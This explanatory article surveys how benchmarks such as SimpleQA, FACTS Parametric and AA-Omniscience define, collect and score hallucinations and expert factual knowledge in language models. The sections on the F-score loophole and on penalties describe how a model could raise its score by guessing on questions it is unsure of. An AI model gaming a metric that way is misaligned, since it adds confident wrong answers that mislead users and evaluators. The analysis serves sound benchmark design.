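# How benchmarks measure hallucination and expert scientific knowledge in language models

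## What counts as a hallucination, and what are the parts of a benchmark?

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated claim by a language model that is false or that the model's knowledge or supplied sources do not support. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People now use them for expert work in fields such as biology, where a reader may not notice an invented gene function or a reference to a paper that does not exist. To estimate how often models hallucinate, researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a fixed method of marking the responses. They use similar benchmarks to measure how much expert science a model knows.

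Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text, teaching it to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. They then fine-tune the model, typically using people's ratings of its responses, so that it follows instructions and behaves helpfully. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains to biologists, the resulting system predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts.

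For example, in November 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. One real expansion is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

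Each response has the form of a correct answer, although Claude's expansion of PGGB does not fit the letters. Ordinary text is full of acronyms followed by capitalised words, so a model can learn that pattern without learning anything about PGGB. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because text repeats them constantly, but a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and a model cannot work it out from a pattern. Repeating such a question can expose a guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a chatbot asked for the title of Kalai's own dissertation gave three different titles, all wrong. The chatbots could have abstained, meaning declined to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring discourages this.

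### Competing definitions

The simplest definition of a hallucination is a false statement about the world. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", and *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, omits the word "plausible". Defining hallucination as falsehood fits users' interests most closely. It also makes hallucination the opposite of factuality, which is a statement's correctness against established outside knowledge, so an outdated answer counts as a hallucination just as an invented one does.

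An older usage concerns grounding, meaning whether a particular source supports a claim. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this usage to 2019 work on machine translation, where the word meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers studying automatic summaries soon applied the word to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true.

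Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, adapt this usage to chatbots, which often answer with no document in front of them. They divide hallucinations by source:

- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, such as a document the user has supplied.
- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it.

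Bang and colleagues illustrate their definition with the Olympic Games. A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is wrong after the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with everything the model had access to, so they count it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. If a user supplies a text that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the text, a model that answers "Paris" is hallucinating under their definition, because the answer contradicts the text even though it is true.

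Bang and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because the remedies differ. Abstaining stops a model from inventing answers but doesn't supply the missing knowledge, as a search tool can. One drawback of the distinction is that a model that repeats a falsehood common on the web does not count as hallucinating, even though it can still mislead people. Another is that outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues draw questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most models have seen, and invent names that no training data should contain.

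Another view defines a hallucination as a wrong answer given where the model should have abstained. Many researchers therefore treat hallucination as a problem of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Liu and colleagues object that calibration does not repair ignorance. In their example, a program that operates web pages fails to detect a "Submit" button. If the program is well calibrated, it will report that it is unsure how to proceed, but the form will still not be sent. This is true but compatible with the calibration view, so the example is better taken as a reason to measure knowledge separately.

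Suppose a user asks who directs the Harwick Museum, and a model replies "Anna Lind" without hedging. Whether this is a hallucination can depend on the definition used and on circumstances that the reply does not reveal.

| Circumstances | A false statement? | Unsupported by training data or supplied text? | Wrong where it should have abstained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data name Lind, who has since retired | Yes | No | Yes, if the benchmark marks every wrong answer this way |
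| The training data do not mention the museum; Lind happens to be the director | No | Yes (extrinsic) | No, because the answer earns a mark |
| Lind is the director, but the user asked what a supplied document says, and it names Paul Orr | No | Yes (intrinsic) | No; the model should have answered "Paul Orr" |

A test that compares a single answer with the truth cannot detect the lucky guess in the middle row.

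Liu and colleagues propose to end the confusion by having the makers of each benchmark state a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). An output then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under those settings. In their example, a user supplies the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The reply that he is fictional and has no address is a hallucination if the reference world is the supplied text, but correct if it is the real world. The scheme is a useful checklist, but it doesn't cover the older definitions as fully as the paper's title suggests. If the reference can neither confirm nor refute a claim, the scheme labels the claim "unknown" rather than a hallucination, whereas researchers who studied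 summaries counted unsupported claims as hallucinations.

Some critics also object to the word "hallucination" itself. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews the dispute and cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. It also reports the philosophical objection that a person who hallucinates misperceives something, whereas a language model is indifferent to truth. Liu and colleagues consider the term too entrenched to replace.

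One can also sort hallucinations by cause. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built 9,448 test items in 65 tasks, each meant to provoke a single kind of failure, and ran 24 models on them. They distinguish these causes:

- Knowledge missing: the model never acquired the fact. The items ask about invented entities, private information and news later than most of the models' training data.
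- Knowledge error: the model has stored something wrong or outdated.
- Reasoning error: the model has the facts but combines them badly.
- Instruction-following error: the model could answer, but its output breaks an explicit constraint, such as a word limit.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall result, an average hallucination rate of 13.9% across the four causes. Wu and colleagues also tried common remedies on a small model, such as showing it worked examples or training it further on reasoning, but none brought a stable improvement across all four. Separating the causes helps developers see what to fix. As a measure of hallucination, however, *PRISM*'s rate is very broad, because it is 100 minus the score. A model that uses a comma after being told to avoid commas has hallucinated by this measure, whereas Liu and colleagues would reserve the word for false claims about the reference world.

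### The parts of a benchmark

Whichever definition of hallucination it uses, a benchmark consists of questions, reference answers, a response format, instructions to the model, a grader and a metric. A fault in any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

The PGGB question would need work before it could serve as a test item, because the letters may have more than one legitimate expansion. Other questions become outdated, as the Olympic example shows. Questions also become less useful when they appear in the training data (contamination), or when the best models get nearly all of them right and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between those models (saturation). In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from its benchmark AA-Omniscience. Most models' scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes in *AA-Omniscience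 v1.1* to the change in questions and not to any change in the models.

A reference answer is the answer that a benchmark's makers treat as correct, but it is sometimes wrong. For the short-answer part of *HalluLens*, a language model generates 5,000 new questions and their answers from Wikipedia pages. Bang and colleagues checked a sample and found that 97.2% of the answers were correct. If the sample is representative, about 140 of the 5,000 reference answers are wrong, and a model that answers one of those questions correctly will be marked wrong.

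The answer format affects what a benchmark can measure. With four options, a model that picks at random scores 25% on average, and most multiple-choice tests offer no way to abstain. Free text removes both problems, but one answer can contain several claims, which makes grading harder. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, for novels about alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize. A grader has to decide whether that response contains one error in two claims or is simply wrong.

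The instructions in a prompt can substantially change a model's score. Kalai and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It answered 37% correctly when the prompt contained only the question, and 46% when the prompt also told it always to make its best guess. Both measurements are sound, but scores from different models can be fairly compared only if the prompts were alike.

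The grader, a program or a second language model, marks the responses and sometimes makes mistakes. In *HalluLens*, the grader is Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta. Bang and colleagues found that it was right 96.7% of the time about whether a response was an abstention and 95.6% of the time about whether an answer was correct. At these error rates, a gap of one or two percentage points between two models means little unless the errors affect both models' scores equally.

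The last part is the metric, the formula that turns marks into a score. "Hallucination rate" is easy to misread because its denominator varies. Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. Artificial Analysis divides it by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. The same set of responses can therefore have a low rate under one formula and a high rate under the other.

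### Knowledge and the tendency to hallucinate

A model can do well on one of these metrics and badly on another because they measure different properties. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, measures knowledge. Hallucination tendency is how the model responds when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* to measure both, arguing that reliable use requires factual accuracy and recognition of gaps in knowledge.

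Two models from 2026 show the contrast. MiniCPM5-2B is small, with 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted only 29% of the questions and answered 8% of the total correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is much more capable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in April, it had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The published percentages imply roughly the following results, with wrong answers subtracted from correct ones in the last row.

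| Per 100 questions | MiniCPM5-2B | GPT-5.5 (highest setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 57 |
| Wrong | 20 | 37 |
| Abstained or partly answered | 72 | 6 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 22% | 86% |
| Wrong, as a share of full answers given | about 70% | about 40% |
| Net score | −12 | 20 |

GPT-5.5's 86% means that when the model lacked the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one. As bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) points out, it does not mean that most of the model's answers are hallucinations. When MiniCPM5-2B lacked the right answer, it usually abstained, which is the better behavior. But the answers it does give deserve less trust, since only about three in ten are right, compared with six in ten for GPT-5.5.

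A model can have wide knowledge without guessing so often. In the same comparison, bb.lv reports hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. When the benchmark was released, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rate, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked high mainly because of their accuracy.

By December 2026 the leader on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers in every 100 questions. But two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a model even smaller than MiniCPM5-2B, at 8%. In the September results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which used the older question set, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A hallucination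 rate means very little without the accuracy, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%.

### Earlier benchmarks

Researchers did not always separate the two properties. TriviaQA (2017) consists of questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and Natural Questions (2019) consists of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. Their makers designed them for systems that find answers in documents, but others later used them as closed-book tests, in which a model must answer from what it learned in training. As models improved, the questions became too easy to distinguish the best ones, and plain accuracy treated an abstention like a mistake. TruthfulQA (2022) instead asks questions that invite a popular misconception. It became a standard test of hallucination, but Bang and colleagues consider this use wrong because a model that repeats a misconception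 is usually faithful to its training data. They also found incorrect reference answers, questions whose answers change with time, and scoring that penalised models too heavily. They judged the test saturated because its questions had entered training data. To address such problems, newer benchmarks ask about more obscure facts and count abstentions separately, and their makers keep the questions private or generate new ones for each test. The older material is still in use, however. For example, 471 of *PRISM*'s items are in a category named after TruthfulQA.

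## How are short factual questions written and checked?

The simplest way to test a language model's factual recall is to ask closed-book questions that each have a single fact as the answer. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, quickly became the standard test of this kind, and several later benchmarks are based on its method or are meant to correct it.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to write the 4,326 questions. According to Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, each question had to meet these criteria:

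- It has a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. The trainer has to ask for the city or the company.
- The answer stays the same over time. A question about a television character's partner has to name the season. Trainers could not simply add "as of 2023", which Wei and colleagues considered contrived.
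- A web page supports the answer, and the trainer supplies the link.
- Someone could have answered it on 31 December 2023, which rules out later events that only newer models could know about.
- At least one of four responses from OpenAI's models is wrong.

The question "When did *Cry Pretty* go gold?" does not specify how precise the date should be or which country's award counts, and some readers will not know that *Cry Pretty* is an album. The version in SimpleQA names the singer, Carrie Underwood, and asks for the day, month and year of certification by the RIAA, the trade association of the American record industry. The reference answer is October 23, 2018. Because the question asks for a full date, a grader does not have to decide whether "2018" is precise enough.

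To apply the last criterion, the trainer read the four responses and marked each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to write a new question. For most of the project all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Near the end OpenAI replaced one of these models with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in some easier questions and made the benchmark more informative about small models.

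SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models answered it wrongly. This rule is lenient, since a question could stay even if the other three models were right. It also matters for measuring hallucination, because it excluded any question on which all four models abstained, however obscure the question was.

ChatGPT screened the drafts for missing units, answers that could change and questions with more than one answer, and trainers revised the questions it flagged. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether it had one indisputable answer that would not change. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers did not match or the second trainer objected to it.

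The trainers gave two to four sources for each question, from at least two different websites, such as Wikipedia and IMDb. This protects against a mistake on one site, but less well against a mistake that sites copy from each other, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions. After a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the benchmark's questions were still faulty.

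### SimpleQA Verified

Trainers who check questions one at a time will not notice repetition across a collection. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found that 119 of the questions, or 2.7%, asked when municipalities in Colombia were founded. Another group asked for the codes of regional transport offices in India. They suspect that the trainers had the wrong incentives. Presumably a trainer who had found one difficult question could produce more by changing the name of the town.

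They cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions in these steps:

| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 |
| Allow only one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 809 | 1,855 |
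| Balance answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, answers other than numbers | 101 | 1,117 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numbers | 44 | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Haas and colleagues removed half of the discarded questions because they shared a source with another question or resembled one. To find questions with similar meanings, they used a model that turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions about similar things have similar lists. For example, they kept a question about the municipality of Tipacoque and removed ones about Motavita and Turbo.

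In the next step, Haas and colleagues left out 809 questions that relied on publishers whose websites include instructions limiting what AI companies may do with their pages. These questions were not necessarily bad.

Balancing was necessary because 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers were dates, so a model that was bad at dates would have seemed bad at recalling facts in general. Dates make up 22% of the answers in the final set, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a description of the benchmark by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs it independently.

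To resolve conflicts, Haas and colleagues compared the original sources with answers from several models that could search the web. For non-numerical questions, they corrected what they could and removed questions that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer. They kept a numerical question only if all the sources gave figures within 5% of the reference answer. For a reference answer of 1,000 visitors, a source giving 1,040 would be acceptable, but one giving 1,100 would disqualify the question.

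The 5% tolerance applies to differences between sources, not to errors in a model's answer. When grading numerical answers, Haas and colleagues usually require an exact match or allow an error of about 1%. The two steps for conflicting sources removed 12% of the questions left at that stage.

This cleaning made the benchmark easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0 to 58.4 after Haas and colleagues checked the sources and set acceptable ranges for numerical answers. They then removed the 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. The final score therefore depends partly on how difficult they wanted the benchmark to be.

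### Questions from users, documents and databases

SimpleQA's trainers chose their own subjects, and some of their questions, such as when Tipacoque was founded, matter to few people. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) started instead from questions that reflect the interests of many users. Their closed-book benchmark, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions and is one of four tests in a suite from Google. "Parametric" refers to knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Popular subjects tend to be easy, so they chose the least frequent topics among those that enough users cared about. Some questions read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown", which has the reference answer "Corpus Christi, Texas".

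Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and produced a provisional answer to each candidate question. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer. They assume that all language models were trained on Wikipedia, so a model that answers incorrectly is more likely to have failed to retain the fact than never to have encountered it.

Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then tried to answer the questions without search. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that any model answered correctly. Finally, three people independently checked each remaining question and answer against the web and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact. If they corrected a faulty item, another person reviewed the correction.

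Some imprecise questions passed the checks. One published item is "cristian mijares record", with the reference answer "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws". The question does not mention that Mijares is a boxer, and the answer will be wrong if he fights again.

Human checking is slow, which makes a large benchmark expensive to build and update. To automate most of the work for AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues built an agent, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to carry out a series of steps. The agent wrote, filtered and revised 6,000 questions, and people reviewed and validated them. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

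The agent drew its facts from authoritative publications, such as official software documentation, and used the most recent version where it could. It aimed for questions that only an expert could answer, and tests on models from many developers helped to remove easy ones. A question also had to make sense to someone who had never seen the source. The agent revised drafts that failed on this point or were ambiguous, and removed those it could not repair:

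| Problem | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" | The revised question specifies a Privy Council case from 2020 |
| Relies on the source | "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" | The revised question names the language, JavaScript, and the operation that causes the error |
| Ambiguous | How much would the Bingham Canyon mine produce each year at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound? | Removed |
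| Relies on the source | On what date did the Python 3.13 documentation last change? | Removed |

The legal question has many possible answers unless it includes the court and the year. The mining question is harder to fix, presumably because the answer depends on whose projection is used.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may be worded in a way that suits GPT-5 and related models. Many of the sources also come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

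Automation makes the benchmark easier to renew. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, v1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published from the first version, added new ones, and fixed those that were ambiguous or wrong. It keeps most of the new questions private too, but publishes a sample. Across 86 models, it found that net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

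*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates a new set of questions for each test from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. For example, a "place of birth" link might connect Robin Williams to Chicago. The benchmark draws people, businesses, paintings and other entities at random, giving priority to less common types, and selects three facts about each to ask for, using a question template. For Williams, the model has to write an overview of about 200 words that includes his occupation, place of birth and children. The responses are longer than SimpleQA's, but each of the three facts still has a short reference answer.

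Because the draw is random, one model may get an easier set than another. Robertson and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each question with this formula and adjust the model's accuracy accordingly:

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

Q represents how difficult each of the three kinds of fact is to recall, and P represents how well known the entity is, based on measures such as page views and the length of its Wikipedia article. Both run from 0 to 1, and α controls how sharply difficulty changes with the gap between them. For example, if α is 5, a fact with a Q of 0.6 has a difficulty of 0.88 for an obscure entity (P = 0.2) but 0.18 for a famous one (P = 0.9).

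New questions are less likely to have leaked into training data, and the adjustment lets the test keep easy questions. However, nobody checks the individual questions before they are given to a model, so errors in the knowledge graph carry over into the reference answers.

### What adversarial filtering does to a score

SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric all use adversarial filtering: their makers prefer questions that chosen models get wrong, or keep only those questions. AA-Omniscience also uses models' results to remove easy questions. This filtering is meant to prevent saturation, but it means that the scores measure performance on unusually hard questions rather than typical ones.

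Suppose a filter removes 700 of 1,000 candidate questions because older models can answer them, and a new model can answer 95% of those 700 and 40% of the remaining 300. The new model scores 40% on the benchmark, but it would have scored 78.5% on the original 1,000 questions. Likewise, a 60% error rate on SimpleQA doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of its users' questions wrong.

Filtering also concentrates errors in the reference answers. If 20 of the 1,000 candidates have a wrong reference answer, models that answer them correctly will be marked wrong, so nearly all 20 will pass the filter. Their share will rise from 2% of the candidates to almost 7% of the final 300. This makes it important to check the answers after filtering, as SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric did.

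Another problem is that a filter can put the models used in it at a disadvantage. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) gives the example of a panel of four models and a filter that keeps a question if fewer than half of them answer correctly. Model A's answer decides whether a question stays when exactly one of the other three models gets it right. If A is wrong, the question stays and lowers A's score. If A is right, the filter removes the question and A gets no credit for it.

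Strictly, this holds only if the scored responses are the same ones used for filtering, and a model may respond differently the next time. But when Li tested the effect on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty also appeared in the same models' responses to a different prompt format.

The disadvantage can also extend to other models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model as the one used to filter the test set. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues (2021) filtered test sets with a single model at a time. These other models fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest, which had no room to fall.

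Li found milder effects with panels of several models. When half of a panel came from one model family, other models in that family were only modestly disadvantaged. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice benchmark that its makers filtered with a panel. The unexplained changes in ranking there were mainly among models that scored close to chance and among descendants of Llama 2, whose family had half of the panel's votes.

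The results of SimpleQA Verified are consistent with such a penalty. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successors, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. Claude Opus 4's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 2.7 points to 0.1.

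But the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change significantly, even though the filter also used Gemini 2.0 Flash. The mix of topics and answer types changed at the same time, so the filter may not be the only cause.

Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by filtering with open-weight models, because they planned to compare proprietary ones. Wei and colleagues filtered only with OpenAI's models, so they tested Anthropic's models as a check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of SimpleQA correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general.

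This check is weakened by the difference in how often the models abstained, which was on 35% of the questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 1% for GPT-4o. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude answered 44.5% correctly and GPT-4o 38.0%. Claude may have been better at choosing which questions to attempt, or the filter may have been harder on OpenAI's models. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from these figures.

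### Closed-book tests and search

One objection to all these benchmarks is that a model with a search engine does not need to remember obscure facts. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a sample of SimpleQA. The models' average accuracy was 30.8% without search and 87.7% with the developers' search tools. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools do almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and recommend it only as a test of memory.

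A closed-book ranking can also be a poor guide to which model is best with search. In August 2026 Braintrust (2026), a company that sells evaluation software, tested models on questions about the news. Adding the same search service improved a GLM model's accuracy by 76.4 percentage points and a GPT model's by 34.2, and the ranking without search did not predict the ranking with it. The FACTS suite has separate tests of memory and search, and some of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues compared did much better on one than on the other:

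| Model | FACTS Parametric, no search | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% (2nd) | 63.9% (13th) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% (10th) | 73.2% (6th) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% (14th) | 67.9% (7th) |

The two tests use different questions, so the gap between the columns does not measure the benefit of search. Cheng and colleagues also removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, which may have lowered the FACTS Search score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same family. Even so, GPT-5 mini's results suggest that a model can use a search engine well while remembering few obscure facts.

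Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs knowledge to search well. If it does not understand an acronym or the context of a request, it may search for the wrong thing. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with one conversation and do not measure how common the problem is. The knowledge that helps a model search may also be more general than the facts in these benchmarks. To look up a legal case, a model needs to know what "remoteness of damage" means, but not the name of the case.

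They also argue that a model that knows more needs to search less, which saves time and money. In tests by Aboah Boateng and colleagues, the developers' search tools cost an average of $20 per 1,000 queries. But an outside search service cost $1.80 and was nearly as accurate on SimpleQA, at 86.1%, so the financial argument is getting weaker.

A better reason to keep closed-book tests is that a model has to decide when to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compares five models on questions they could answer from memory and questions they could not. On the first kind, the models were at least 98.5% accurate without search, so searching was unnecessary. On the second, search raised the accuracy of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast to 83%. One model often chose "not enough information" without searching, even though it was right on 38 of the 39 questions for which it did search.

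A closed-book test that records abstentions can show whether a model detects the limits of its knowledge, but this example shows that a model can detect them and still fail to act. Memory also matters when a model searches, because a long answer can contain dozens of claims and the model may look up only a few. Closed-book tests therefore remain useful for studying what models have learned and whether they abstain when they lack an answer, but someone choosing a model that will have search should test it with search.

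Closed-book accuracy does not measure memory perfectly either, because some models are much more willing to guess than others. When Epoch AI ran SimpleQA Verified with only the question in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models in the prompt that there was no penalty for a wrong answer and that they should give their best guess. The models it retested had declined 15% of questions on average, and with the new instruction they declined under 1%. The new scores compare what the models remember more fairly, but they no longer show which models would have admitted that they did not know.

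## How should right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" be scored?

A benchmark that lets a model abstain needs a rule for scoring an abstention relative to a wrong answer. The choice of rule can reverse the models' ranking.

### The grades

SimpleQA grades a response as correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and as not attempted if it neither contains nor contradicts the reference answer. A response is incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even if that part is hedged. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, where the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.

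An incomplete answer is graded as not attempted, rather than incorrect, if the response acknowledges that part of the answer is missing. For example, when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a response that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter is not attempted.

AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade, "partly correct", for answers that are accurate but not detailed enough. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A partly correct answer earns no points but does not count as a hallucination.

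The formulas below use these symbols:

- c is the number of correct answers.
- w is the number of wrong answers.
- m is the number of partly correct answers, which is always 0 in SimpleQA.
- s is the number of abstentions.
- n is the number of questions, so n = c + w + m + s.

The table applies each formula to three of the models that Wei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA in 2024. They reported the first three metrics, and the other rows follow from their counts.

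| Metric | Formula | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / n | 5.1% | 28.9% | 38.2% |
| Correct given attempted | c / (c + w) | 20.6% | 44.5% | 38.6% |
| F-score | 2c / (n + c + w) | 8.2% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| Net score | 100(c − w) / n | −14.5 | −7.2 | −22.6 |
| Hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience | w / (w + m + s) | 21% | 51% | 98% |
| Hallucination rate in HalluLens | w / (c + w) | 79% | 56% | 61% |

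(Wei and colleagues print 38.0% for GPT-4o's correct given attempted. That must be a slip, since the figure cannot be lower than the accuracy.)

GPT-4o has the best accuracy but the worst net score. Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75% of the questions and got about four in five of its answers wrong, so its hallucination rate is the lowest when the formula includes abstentions in the denominator and the highest when it leaves them out.

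### The loophole in the F-score

Accuracy gives an abstention the same mark as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Correct given attempted counts only the questions a model tries to answer, so a model could score 100% by answering the one question it was surest of and abstaining on the other 4,325.

SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model gets right and the share of its attempted questions it gets right. A harmonic mean is an average that stays low if either number is low. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts needs to get only about 18.5% of all the questions right for the same F-score.

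The F-score still rewards some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a model is about to abstain on a question but could guess instead, with a probability q of being right. The guess adds 1 to the number of attempts whatever happens, and on average it adds q to the number of correct answers. The expected F-score after the guess is therefore

2(c + q) / (n + c + w + 1)

This is higher than the old score, 2c / (n + c + w), if

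(c + q)(n + c + w) > c(n + c + w + 1)

which simplifies to q > c / (n + c + w). The right-hand side is half the F-score, so a guess pays whenever its chance of being right is greater than F/2.

Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with noticing the problem, warn that the F-score rewards a model for guessing when it is at least 50% sure. The threshold is actually half the model's F-score, so it is never above 50% and is far lower for a weak model. For Claude 3 Haiku it was about 4%.

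Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was 17.5%, and it abstained on 35 of every 100 questions. If it had guessed on all 35 and been right a fifth of the time, it would have added 7 correct answers and 28 wrong ones. Its F-score would have risen from 35.0% to 35.9%, and its wrong answers would have risen from 36 to 64 per 100 questions.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues suggest a metric without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs a fixed penalty, k:

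score = (c − kw) / n

On average, a guess gains q points and loses k(1 − q), so it pays only if q is greater than k / (1 + k). The penalty therefore sets how sure a model should be before it answers:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |

The penalty for a wrong answer, k, is hard to choose. Wei and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on what the model is for. A wrong answer does little harm in a pub quiz but a lot in a hospital. With a penalty of 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did this.

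AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 and multiplies the result by 100. Partly correct answers earn 0, so the net score is 100(c − w) / (c + w + m + s). The score ranges from −100 to 100 and is positive only if a model gives more correct answers than wrong ones. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly but does not state the penalty.

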